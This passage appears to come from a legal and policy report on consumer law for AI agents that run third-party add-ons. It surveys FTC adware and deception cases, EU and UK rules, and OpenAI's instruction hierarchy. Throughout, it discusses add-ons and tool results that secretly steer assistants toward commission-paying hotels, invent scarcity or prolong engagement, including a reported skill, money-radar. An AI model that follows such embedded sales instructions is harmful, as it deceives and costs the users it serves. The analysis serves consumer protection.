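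In November 2006 the FTC announced a settlement with Zango and two of its principals. The FTC had charged that installing the adware without disclosure was deceptive and that making it hard to remove was unfair. Zango had given its files names like those of system software, supplied uninstall tools that didn't work, and added code that could secretly reinstall the adware. Zango gave up $3 million, about four cents per installation, and agreed to obtain express consent in future. That consent had to be separate from the licence agreement, according to the legal news service Out-Law. Zango also had to monitor its distributors and everyone they recruited.

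The FTC settled similar charges against DirectRevenue and four of its principals in February 2007. Removing DirectRevenue's adware took ten steps, including downloading more software and turning off firewalls. Under the settlement, the company could no longer show ads on computers that had received its adware before October 2005, unless the computers' owners gave fresh consent. DirectRevenue gave up $1.5 million, but Commissioner Jon Leibowitz dissented because the company's owners apparently kept more than $20 million, the FTC reported.

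These cases suggest that an add-on's author can't escape responsibility by leaving the deception to distributors. They also draw attention to the businesses that pay for the selling, such as the hotel that pays a commission. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Jon Leibowitz* pointed to other settlements that required advertisers to investigate before using adware and to check periodically how their ads reached people.

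The settlements had limits. Edelman and Howes (2006), in *Bad Practices Continue at Zango, Notwithstanding Proposed FTC Settlement and Zango's Claims*, described eight types of conduct that they believed broke the proposed settlement's terms within weeks of its announcement. In 2008, a New York court rejected the state attorney general's claims against DirectRevenue. It held, among other things, that DirectRevenue did not have to give up its profits, because consumers had paid nothing for the software.

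### Lenovo and Superfish

In August 2014 Lenovo, one of the world's largest computer makers, began selling laptops in the United States that came with VisualDiscovery, an advertising program developed by the software company Superfish. If a shopper moved the cursor over a picture of an owl pendant on a site such as Amazon, the program showed pop-up ads for similar pendants from Superfish's retail partners.

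According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Lenovo (United States) Inc.*, Lenovo had helped shape the program. Superfish already had a similar product, but Lenovo wanted the ads to appear in every browser, including any the owner installed later. So Superfish added a tool from another company, Komodia, that placed the program between the browser and every website the owner visited. The program could then read even encrypted traffic, including passwords and medical information, although it sent only limited browsing data to Superfish.

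The software did this by replacing websites' digital certificates, which prove to a browser that a site is genuine, with its own. It didn't properly check the originals first, so browsers stopped warning people about fake sites. Every laptop had the same encryption key, protected by the password "komodia", which security researchers cracked in less than an hour.

Lenovo missed two chances to prevent or limit the damage. Superfish had warned that antivirus companies might flag the Komodia tool, but Lenovo approved it without asking for more information. In September 2014, a security researcher told Lenovo about problems with encrypted sites. Lenovo began installing a safer version of VisualDiscovery in December, but it kept shipping laptops with the original and did not update those it had already sold. Over 750,000 Americans bought a laptop with VisualDiscovery, and more than half of them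 got the original version.

Lenovo did not tell buyers about VisualDiscovery before they paid. When buyers first visited a shopping site, they saw a pop-up saying the program would help them find similar products and the best prices. Closing the pop-up counted as agreeing to use the program. Buyers could refuse by clicking a small link, but this stopped only the ads, and the program kept intercepting their traffic. Uninstalling it did not close the security holes.

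The complaint named only Lenovo and had three counts:

- Lenovo deceived buyers by not adequately disclosing that the program would intercept their traffic.
- It acted unfairly by installing such software without adequate notice or consent.
- It acted unfairly by failing to take reasonable steps to check the security of software that a third party had written.

The last count is the most relevant to agents. The FTC alleged that Lenovo had no written security policy for third-party software, did not require Superfish by contract to protect users' data, and could have found the security holes with readily available and fairly cheap checks.

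Lenovo settled with the FTC and 32 states in September 2017. According to the FTC, Lenovo must get the owner's affirmative consent before adware like Superfish runs, and must maintain a security programme for preinstalled software, with outside audits, for 20 years. ITPro's *Lenovo banned from installing bloatware on its laptops after Superfish* put the payment at $3.5 million, less than $5 per laptop.

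The FTC's two commissioners agreed on the settlement but disagreed about whether hiding the ads was deceptive. In a statement quoted by WRAL TechWire, Terrell McSweeny argued that it was, and that hiding how the program slowed browsing was deceptive too. Ohlhausen (2017), in *Statement of Acting Chairman Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, replied that the FTC has generally treated silence as deceptive in only two situations. One is a half-truth, such as advertising that many people who take a sugar pill don't die of cancer. The other is selling something that falls below the minimum people expect, such as a normal-looking car that can't go faster than 35 miles per hour. Ohlhausen thought the interception of traffic fell below that minimum but the ads did not, because people expect advertising software to be intrusive.

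A hidden commission might be easier to challenge under Ohlhausen's test than the pop-ups were. If the assistant in the hotel example calls the 140-euro room the best choice without mentioning the commission, it is arguably telling a half-truth. People may also expect honest advice, at a minimum, from a personal assistant, although the FTC did not have to consider anything like this.

Lenovo was most like a company that ships an agent with a partner's add-on already installed. Lenovo chose the program, asked for changes and preinstalled it. A registry that lists thousands of skills has usually done none of this, so the case is weaker evidence of what a registry must check.

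### Paid rankings and manipulative design

LendEDU ran a website that compared student loans and other financial products, and it told consumers that its information was objective and unbiased. In 2020 the FTC alleged that LendEDU sold higher positions in its rankings, and that most reviews of LendEDU on an outside site came from its employees or their families, friends and associates. The FTC charged LendEDU and three of its managers with deception, and they settled for $350,000.

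The deception was claiming to be objective while selling the rankings. A skill described as finding "the best hotel for you" makes a similar claim, which would be misleading if commissions determined the order. A skill can openly list partner hotels first without making that claim, as long as the person reading the list is also told that partners come first.

The FTC can also act against unfair practices when a company has said nothing false. In December 2022 Epic Games, the maker of the video game *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million in refunds. The FTC alleged that a confusing arrangement of buttons led players to buy items with a single press, for example while trying to preview an item or wake the game from sleep mode. Epic also locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. The FTC treated the unauthorised charges as unfair. An agent with access to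 its user's card could cause the same kind of harm by buying an item when the user had only said it looked nice.

In 2023 the FTC sued Amazon, alleging that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. Amazon's internal name for the cancellation process was "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. In September 2025, shortly before the trial, a judge ruled that Amazon had broken a law on online subscriptions by collecting billing details before disclosing the terms. Amazon then settled for $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion for refunds. The settlement also covered two senior executives. Amazon did not admit wrongdoing.

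An AI assistant can also obstruct a cancellation. But Epic and Amazon designed their own systems, so neither case settles how to divide blame between a merchant and the author of a sales skill the merchant installs.

### A chatbot's promise

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets and applied after travelling, and Air Canada refused the reduction.

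The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

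The ruling suggests that a merchant would be held responsible for what its assistant tells customers, even if a skill's author wrote the misleading line, and that a link to the correct terms may not be a defence. But it doesn't bind other courts, and it did not involve an add-on. It is also less helpful in case C, where there may be no merchant running the assistant.

### The Honey dispute

Honey is a browser extension, owned by PayPal, that looks for discount codes when people shop online. The dispute over Honey is about who gets the commission on a sale. Suppose a reviewer's affiliate link leads someone to a $100 coat, and the shop pays a 5% commission to whoever supplied the last link before the purchase. The reviewer should receive $5. If an extension adds its own link at checkout, the $5 goes to the extension's owner instead. The shopper pays the same price either way.

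Online creators accuse Honey of secretly replacing their links in this way, according to *Honey/PayPal Commission Theft Allegations*, a page by Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms representing them. A federal judge in California dismissed their complaint in November 2025 because it did not show that their contracts with merchants entitled them to the commissions (Bloomberg Law, *PayPal's Honey Sheds Influencers' Affiliate Link Hijacking Suit*, 2025). The creators filed a new version in January 2026 that included contract terms from merchants such as Bergdorf Goodman (PPC Land, *Influencers strike back with detailed contracts showing Honey violated terms*).

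On 22 June 2026, the judge refused to dismiss the case this time, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* (2026). The judge found the creators' claims plausible, but the creators still have to prove them. The case remained pending on 29 July 2026, with no settlement, according to Levine's *PayPal Honey Affiliate Lawsuit* (2025, since updated).

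Honey's users have had less success. In June 2026 a judge dismissed a suit by British users, who could not connect the money they sought to anything they had lost, according to Bloomberg Law's *Honey Browser Extension Defeats Consumer Discount Deception Suit* (2026). The judge also rejected their privacy claim, writing that "the very purpose of the extension plaintiffs downloaded was to track their browsing", according to MediaPost's *Honey Browser Extension Defeats Privacy Claim* (2026). The users appealed in July.

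People who install a free add-on could face the same difficulty. If a skill only attaches an affiliate link, its user loses nothing and may have no claim, although a reviewer who loses a commission might have one. The traveller who pays 50 euros too much for a room has a clearer loss, but she would have to prove that the add-on caused it.

PayPal also failed to force some users' claims into private arbitration because a judge found that the agreements were not conspicuous enough, according to Daily Journal's *Attorney prevails against PayPal in first oral argument over browser* (2026). An add-on author who hides a commission notice in a file that few users open might have similar trouble showing that users agreed to it.

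Google acted faster than the courts, tightening the Chrome Web Store's rules for extensions in March 2025, about three months after the first lawsuits. An extension may now add an affiliate link only if this gives the user a direct and transparent benefit related to the extension's main function, and only after the user takes a related action. Its developer must also disclose the affiliate programme prominently on the store page, in the extension itself and before installation. A registry of skills could adopt the same rule, but it would not stop a skill from ranking hotels by commission, because it covers only links.

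### Supplying the means of deception

A person can break Section 5 without speaking to a consumer. In 1922 the US Supreme Court held Winsted Hosiery responsible for selling falsely labelled woollen clothing to shops, because this gave the shops the means to deceive their customers. The Court rejected Winsted's argument that it had deceived nobody because the shops knew the labels were false. Lawyers now call this "means and instrumentalities" liability.

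The FTC applied the doctrine to an AI tool in September 2024. Rytr sold a writing service with 43 functions, one of which produced customer reviews. The complaint, *In the Matter of Rytr LLC*, describes a session in which a user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo". The tool wrote a review as if from a delighted dog owner, saying the pet smelled better and shed less. Twenty-four subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, and one had generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services.

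The FTC's majority concluded that Rytr's review-writing function had little or no legitimate use and was likely useful only for posting fake reviews. The FTC also charged Rytr with unfairness. Truth in Advertising's *TINA Comment to FTC re Rytr proposed order* (2024) supported the majority, pointing out that users didn't have to enter anything about their own experience of a product. Rytr agreed to stop offering review-writing services, and the FTC approved the final order in December 2024 by three votes to two.

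Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the FTC had not identified any published review from Rytr. He argued that the tool could help an honest customer write a first draft, and that if the possibility of misuse were enough to make a product unlawful, makers of pencils and word processors would be liable too. In his view, the supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses should be liable only if it knows or has reason to know that the customer will use it unlawfully. Holyoak, who also dissented, added that Rytr offered up to three versions of each draft, which would make little sense if the company expected users to post them unread.

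Ferguson later became the FTC's chairman, and in December 2025 the FTC set the order aside with Rytr's consent. It cited the Trump administration's policy of removing burdens on AI innovation and also argued that Rytr had not broken the law. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which the doctrine may apply. The table's last column gives invented examples of add-ons that might fit them.

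| When a supplier may be liable | Why the FTC found that Rytr did not fit | An add-on that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| It gives sellers deceptive marketing material | The complaint did not allege that Rytr itself created such material | A skill that tells a shop's assistant to announce "only two left" whatever the stock |
| Its product is inherently deceptive | The tool could draft honest reviews | A script that only disguises paid results as unpaid ones |
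| It knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will break the law | The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of unlawful use, or that anyone had published a review | A sales tool whose author keeps supplying a merchant known to use it for fake discounts |

Ferguson and the majority disagreed more about the evidence than about the doctrine, and no court ruled on either view. Ferguson accepted that a tool whose only reasonable use is deception would be unlawful, and the majority thought Rytr's tool fit that description. It is hard to imagine an honest reason to generate 83,000 reviews of moving companies, but high output alone doesn't prove that Rytr knew what its customers were doing.

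Most marketing skills resemble the Rytr tool as Ferguson saw it, because a copywriter can use them honestly. A skill that instructs the agent to lie looks more like Winsted's labels. What a registry knows about a skill could also matter, although listing a skill is not the same as making it. OpenClaw removed money-radar after Unit 42 reported it. A registry that left such a skill available after a credible report would find it harder to claim it didn't know.

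### From a display to an adviser

Adware changed what appeared on the screen, but an add-on can change the agent that advises the user. The shopper with a Lenovo laptop could still compare the shop's own owl pendants with those in the pop-up. A traveller who asks her agent for a hotel may see only its recommendation. She can't close an advertisement and return to the original page, because the agent did the search for her.

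An add-on's influence on an AI agent is harder to prove than what happened in these earlier cases. Zango's pop-ups were visible, and engineers could take VisualDiscovery apart to see how it worked, but a recommendation that an add-on has influenced can look exactly like one it hasn't. Proof is also harder because a model follows a sales instruction less reliably than VisualDiscovery followed its code. And no one in the earlier cases had to divide blame between the author of an instruction and the company that trained the model to follow it.

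The remedies don't fully carry over to agent add-ons either. Zango had to label its pop-ups, but labels had little apparent effect in the e-book experiment. The parallel is closer for removal. Uninstalling VisualDiscovery left its security holes open, just as removing an add-on can leave its note in the agent's memory.

LendEDU is the closest precedent for the hotel example because it also sold influence over advice. But LendEDU both promised objectivity and sold the rankings. With an add-on, the company behind the assistant may make that promise, while an add-on author it has never dealt with earns the commission.

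## Consumer law as it applies to AI agents

Consumer law governs how businesses treat customers, so applying it starts with identifying the business. In case B, the business is the merchant whose assistant does the selling. In case C, the traveller runs the assistant herself, and the add-on's author, whom she may never have heard of, profits from its advice.

### The merchant's assistant in the UK

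The clearest official statement on case B is *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, which the UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), published on 9 March 2026. Under this guidance, a business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. A merchant who installs a sales skill therefore can't pass the blame to the skill's author. If the skill makes the assistant say that only two coats are left when the stockroom is full, the merchant has misled the customer, even if nobody at the shop had read the skill's file.

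The CMA expects businesses to discuss compliance with their suppliers, test an agent before releasing it, have someone with experience review its conversations regularly, and correct its prompts quickly if something goes wrong. A business that breaks consumer law may have to compensate customers and pay a fine. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the statute behind the guidance, sets the maximum fine at 10% of worldwide turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher, so a small firm could be fined more than 10% of its turnover.

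One of the CMA's examples is close to the hotel-search add-on. A company uses its own agent to ask customers what they want and recommend the cheapest matching deals. The company should tell them how much of the market it has searched, how it ranks the results and what links it has with suppliers. An author who runs a hotel-comparison server for profit offers much the same service, but the results reach travellers through their own agents instead of one the author runs.

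The comparison with an employee also does not fit case C, because if anyone employs the assistant there, it is the traveller, who loses 50 euros.

### Who counts as the trader in case C

The main EU law on misleading sales is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It defines a trader as anyone acting for purposes relating to their business, or acting on behalf of someone who is. It defines a commercial practice as any act, omission or communication by a trader that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. This second definition largely determines what the directive covers (DSA Observatory, 2026).

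These definitions don't require the trader to have deployed the assistant or to have a contract with the person the assistant misleads, so several parties could qualify.

| Party in case C | Reason to treat it as the trader | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Add-on author | Earns a commission by promoting rooms | May be a hobbyist, or hard to identify |
| Hotel | Pays for the promotion | May not know how the author wins bookings |
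| Company that supplies the assistant | Supplies the user with a product of its own | Earns nothing from the booking and may not know about the commission |
| Registry | Helps the user find the add-on | Promotes the add-on, if anything, and not the room |

The add-on's developer is the party most likely to count as a trader. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Kamenova* (2018) that whether an online seller is a trader depends on the circumstances, such as whether the person sells regularly and for profit. A programmer who leaves one affiliate link in a weekend project might not qualify, but one who has negotiated a 12 per cent commission with a hotel chain almost certainly would.

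It is harder to treat the supplier of the assistant as the trader responsible for the hotel pitch. In *RLvS* (2013), the Court of Justice held that the directive could not be used against a newspaper publisher that had printed sponsored articles without marking them as advertisements. The directive was aimed at the companies that had paid for the articles to promote their products. A framework maker has an even better defence than the publisher, because nobody paid it. But it is still a trader when it promotes its own product. If it tells customers that its assistant gives impartial advice while knowing that popular add-ons rank hotels by commission, that claim could itself be misleading.

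Once a regulator has found a trader, the hotel example fits the directive fairly well. Hiding the commercial purpose of a practice is a misleading omission if it is likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, such as booking the room at 140 euros. The directive also bans some practices outright, including search results that don't clearly disclose payments made for a higher ranking. EU legislators explained in 2019 that a higher commission can count as such a payment if it specifically leads to a higher ranking. An author who lists partner hotels first because they pay 12 per cent comes close to this banned practice. But the ban covers results given in response to "a consumer's online search query", so it may not apply here, because the agent wrote the query.

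UK law is slightly clearer about who is covered, because the 2024 Act expressly includes a trader who promotes another trader's product.

Identifying the author may be harder than classifying them. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the directive applies to any trader targeting consumers in the EU, even one based elsewhere. That is little help if the author is known only by a user name on a registry and the commission goes to an account in another country.

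### EU rules for platforms, AI systems and products

Three newer EU laws seem more relevant to AI agents, but they add little in case C.

Articles 25 and 26 of the Digital Services Act apply to online platforms, which store users' content and spread it to the public. Article 25 forbids platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate people. Article 26 requires them to label each advertisement, name the advertiser and whoever paid for it, and give the main reasons for showing it to that person. A registry that publishes third parties' skills probably qualifies as a platform, much as an app store does, unless the business is small enough to be exempt. It would then have to label any skill whose author had paid for a prominent listing. The two articles do not cover what a skill does after installation, or most merchants' chat windows, because private conversations are not spread to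 the public. Article 25 also does not apply to practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers.

Another part of the same law may matter more for case C. A hosting service isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it can lose this protection if it doesn't act promptly once it knows. A registry could therefore lose the protection if it fails to act on a detailed complaint that a skill hides its commissions.

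**The AI Act.** Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if four things are true:

- the system uses such a technique;
- the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision;
- the person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
- this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

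A secret preference for partner hotels might meet the first three conditions, but a loss of €50 is hardly significant harm. A skill that pushed people in financial trouble towards payday loans would be more likely to meet all four, and a separate ban covers systems that exploit a person's economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban applies to those who market an AI system, put it into service or use it, so it clearly covers a merchant in case B. An author in case C could argue that a text file is not an AI system and that the traveller was the one using the AI system.

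The Act also places duties along the supply chain, but these mostly concern high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. Companies that supply tools for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give its maker the information it needs. This duty exempts tools published under a free and open-source licence, which would include many skills. Shopping assistants are not on the high-risk list. The law firm Goodwin (2025) says chatbots and customer-service assistants face "minimal obligations" under the Act. The main one is to make clear that the user is dealing with an AI, which does not involve disclosing who is paying for its advice.

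The ban on manipulation took effect on 2 February 2025, and the duty to reveal that a chatbot is an AI followed on 2 August 2026. EU legislators have since finalised amendments called the Digital Omnibus (covered in the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *European Digital Compliance*, 2026). The amendments postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, but the delay makes almost no difference to sales add-ons.

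The revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer for a defective product without proving negligence, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. But it compensates only for death, injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted data. An inflated hotel bill is a purely financial loss, so the traveller could not recover her 50 euros from anyone under it.

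The directive could matter more for add-ons that seek engagement, because its definition of injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. Someone who became ill after months with a companion add-on that discouraged them from leaving might have a claim, if they could show that the add-on was defective and had caused the illness. The claim could also fail if an exclusion applied. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though an author who earns commissions would struggle to rely on that exclusion. It also excludes mere information, and a skill written in plain English could be classed as either information or software.

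### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text. The Act would apply 12 months after entering into force and, according to one published timetable, would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

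Unlike a directive, the new law would apply directly in every member state. This would allow the Commission to act against some cross-border practices and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). In cross-border cases, national authorities would need the power to impose fines of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

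The proposal would generally ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, so it would cover a merchant's chat window that the Digital Services Act leaves out. The proposal would also ban ten specific dark patterns in all circumstances. These include false claims that a product is almost sold out and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, as The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports. In case B, a skill that falsely claims that stock is low or keeps nagging customers would break these rules, and nobody would have to prove its effect on an average customer. In case C, the skill has no interface of its own. Its words appear in another company's chat window, so a court would have to decide whether the skill's author "operates" that window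 in any sense.

The rules on AI agents, in Article 26, cover software that can take actions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding contracts, without human intervention. Companies that offer such software to consumers would have to let each user choose whether to confirm every contract, only certain contracts (such as those above a set price) or none. A chatbot that can only recommend a hotel would fall outside Article 26, but the general ban on manipulation would still apply to its operator.

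If an agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest involving the merchant, Article 26 would also require the agent to disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever setting the user had chosen. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, calls this "a duty of loyalty" written as a product specification. An agent funded by commissions would have to ask before booking a room that a subscription-funded agent could book on its own.

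Suppose the traveller has told her assistant to book anything suitable under 150 euros without asking. Whether she would learn about the 16.80-euro commission depends on who counts as the provider:

1. If the company that supplies the assistant takes the commission, the rule plainly applies. The assistant must tell her and wait for her answer.
2. If the add-on's author takes it and the add-on makes the booking itself, the add-on might qualify as an automated system in its own right. The law firm Bristows thinks the definition may cover even simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules, according to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. The author would then be the provider and would owe her the disclosure.
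3. If the author's skill only ranks the hotels and the assistant makes the booking with another tool, the author has not supplied anything that concludes contracts. The company behind the assistant has, but it receives no payment and may have no conflict of interest.

The traveller overpays by the same amount in all three versions, but the third may escape the rule. Legislators could close this gap by requiring disclosure of any payment that depends on the agent's choice, whoever receives it. They would then have to decide how the company behind the assistant would learn of a private deal between an author and a hotel.

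Article 26 does not cover financial services. The commission rule would therefore not apply to Money-radar, the documented skill that sent users to brokerages and banks through its author's referral links, even if its author counted as a provider.

Reactions to the proposal have been broadly favourable, though critics want more. The European consumer organisation BEUC supports it. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) gave their first assessments of the draft in *Digitalregeln*. The law professor Christoph Busch welcomed rules on buying agents because neither the Digital Services Act nor the AI Act has any. The Commission's impact assessment draws on Busch's research on agents.

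CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, which summarises a paper Busch published in July 2026, also points out that EU law protects consumers from dark patterns but gives no equivalent protection to the agents acting for them, a problem that Article 26 does not solve. EU law also does not settle who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing. Article 26 puts duties on the companies that supply agents, so a seller who writes a tool description to mislead other people's agents would have to be pursued under the general rules on unfair practices, which assume that a human reads the message.

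The proposal makes one useful change on engagement. According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), continuing to use a service would count as a commercial decision. An AI companion that uses a trick to delay a user's goodbye could then be acting unfairly even if the user never buys anything. The proposal also recognises that certain AI interactions can encourage compulsive use, but companies would mostly have to provide only an off switch.

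Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that this leaves too much work to users. The Commission considered switching such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred to opt in. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, also worries that companies could use the off switch to defend themselves against charges of manipulation. Add-ons pose a further problem because a switch supplied with the assistant may not affect a skill's instruction to keep the user talking.

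### Federal and state law in the United States

In case C, it is easier to identify a defendant under American federal law. Section 5 of the FTC Act applies to most people and companies engaged in commerce, regardless of who deployed the assistant. An author who conceals a commission on a recommendation could be liable, and so could a hotel that knowingly pays for this. In case B, the merchant is liable for its own assistant in the usual way.

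The FTC's Endorsement Guides explain how Section 5 applies to recommendations. Endorsers should clearly and conspicuously disclose any connection with the seller that could affect the endorsement's credibility and that the audience would not expect. The guides have long covered reviewers who earn money through affiliate links. Advertisers should also instruct and monitor their endorsers, and intermediaries can be liable for their part in a deceptive endorsement. The guides are not themselves binding. They define an endorser as an actual or apparent individual, group or institution, and it is unclear whether an AI assistant fits that definition. The FTC could avoid the question by relying on its 2015 policy on disguised advertising, under which a message can be deceptive simply because people don't recognise it as an advertisement.

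Enforcement is weaker. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5 alone, and individuals can't sue under it. To recover her 50-euro loss, the traveller would have to sue under her state's consumer protection law.

The FTC has so far mainly gathered information about engagement. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies with companion chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they make money from user engagement, develop and approve characters, and monitor harm. The inquiry imposes no new duties. Its question about characters is relevant to add-ons because people outside the companies write many of the characters.

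Some states have passed rules of their own.

| State law | Whom it binds | Main requirement | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's companion chatbot law (in force since January 2026) | Operators of companion chatbots | Reveal that the chatbot is an AI if people could be misled; have a protocol for suicidal users; remind known minors to take breaks | Excludes bots used only for customer service, so most of case B; in case C, covers operators of companions but not authors as such |
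| New York's AI companion law (since November 2025) | Operators of AI companions | Have a protocol for suicidal users; remind users every three hours that the companion isn't human | Much the same |
| Utah's mental health chatbot law (since May 2025) | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | Label advertisements in the conversation and disclose any sponsor | Sponsored advice, but only from these chatbots |
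| Utah's AI law (since May 2024) | Anyone accused of breaking the state's consumer laws | No defence that generative AI made the statement | Case B, and an author or supplier in case C who is otherwise liable |
| California's AB 316 (since January 2026) | Anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm | No defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously | The same |

The laws on AI companions require reminders and safety measures but don't forbid operators from prolonging conversations. An early version of California's bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage heavy use, but legislators removed that restriction before passing the bill.

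California's AB 316 and Utah's AI law stop defendants from blaming the model. A merchant accused of inventing scarcity, for example, can't respond that the assistant made it up. The word "modified" in the California law might even cover an author whose skill changed how an agent behaves. But both laws only remove a defence, so the traveller must still show that a particular defendant owed her a duty and caused her loss. Each defendant may also still argue that someone else was to blame.

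In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet. Legal 500 reports that, on the evidence so far, the court found that Comet's users, who give the agent its instructions, are the ones accessing Amazon's systems under federal computer crime law. This helps users who want to use their own agent at a shop. The ruling doesn't imply that users are also responsible for an add-on's hidden preferences, because directing an agent to a website isn't the same as agreeing to be steered.

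### A label that only the model reads

Suppose the add-on's author does label the commission. The server returns the 140-euro room with a data field marked "sponsored" and another giving the 12 per cent rate. The agent reads both and writes, "I'd take this one." The author has disclosed the commission to the model, but the traveller doesn't know about it.

Disclosing sponsorship in a data field in the agent's context is unlikely to be enough under current law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats information as omitted if a trader hides it or provides it in an unclear or untimely way, and judges the omission by its likely effect on an average consumer. The FTC's guides require a disclosure that is difficult to miss and easily understandable by ordinary consumers. Both tests concern what a person can see and understand, so a data field fails them unless the agent passes the information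 on. In the April 2026 flight-booking test, most replies that brought up a sponsored flight did not mention the sponsorship.

The author could argue that the traveller chose to have an agent read for her. Under ordinary agency law, telling someone's representative a fact often counts as telling that person. But the rule has an exception for representatives who act against the person they represent, and an AI model is not a legal representative. The author could also point out that the directive allows for the limits of the medium, and that a server cannot write on the traveller's screen.

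That second argument is reasonable for a server that returns only data, but much weaker for a skill. An author who can write "list partner hotels first" can also write "tell the user that partners pay us a commission", so the medium is hardly a reason to omit the disclosure.

Labels that models can read are still worth having, because an agent can't disclose a payment that nothing in its context reveals. Dzhingarov (2026), in *Adapting UK consumer protection for AI*, argues that the disclosures UK law requires for paid-for articles should be machine-readable, because people increasingly get information through assistants. Busch similarly proposes building disclosure into the technical protocols that agents use. Article 27 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would relax some duties to provide information when both sides of a transaction are automated, which makes it more important to specify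 which facts must still reach a human.

With a machine-readable label, disclosure also depends on two parties. The add-on's author has to supply an accurate label, and the company behind the assistant has to make sure the user sees it. Current law gives the author a reason to supply the label, but it doesn't clearly require the company to pass on a label for a commission the company doesn't receive. Even if the user sees the label, it may not protect her much, since "Sponsored" labels had little apparent effect on what people chose in the e-book experiment.

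## What model makers, frameworks and registries forbid and check

Model providers can train a model to disregard an add-on's sales instructions, and registries can refuse to list the add-on. They can do this before anyone loses money, whereas consumer law is usually enforced afterward.

### Whose instructions count

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The current version, from 29 October 2026, is organised around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The ranking of instructions was already in a version from October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the current version with an earlier one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged".

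| Level | Source of the instruction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's fixed rules | Refuse to help make a bomb |
| System | OpenAI's rules for a particular product or age group | Be stricter with teenagers |
| Developer | The business that builds on the model | "Discuss only our hotels" |
| User | The person using the model | "Find me a quiet room in Ghent" |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults, which context alone can override | Avoid swearing |
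| No authority | Tool results, quoted text, the model's own earlier messages | A tool result that says "always recommend our partner" |

The model should first collect the instructions in the Spec and in the plain text of system, developer and user messages. It should then drop any that conflict with higher-level instructions, that a later message at the same level replaces, or that look like mistakes. It should ignore instructions from anywhere else, unless one of the remaining instructions gives them authority.

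In case B, the developer is the merchant, who has a lot of freedom and can have its assistant favour its own stock. One of the Spec's examples is a shop that tells its assistant not to mention rival stores and to steer customers back to its own products. When a customer asks for a competitor's product, the approved reply is "No", followed by an offer to describe similar items.

OpenAI limits merchants through its root-level and system-level rules, which it calls hard rules because neither developers nor users can override them. It also promises not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. That promise is too general to establish whether it forbids a particular sales line, such as a vague "selling fast".

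The Spec also forbids a model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI or any other model provider. If a user with little money asks about upgrading from the free plan, the model should say that the free plan may be enough. This ban doesn't mention add-on authors, but a broader rule that covers them lets a model pursue only the goals its applicable instructions require. So earning a commission for an author is a legitimate goal only if the author's text counts as an applicable instruction.

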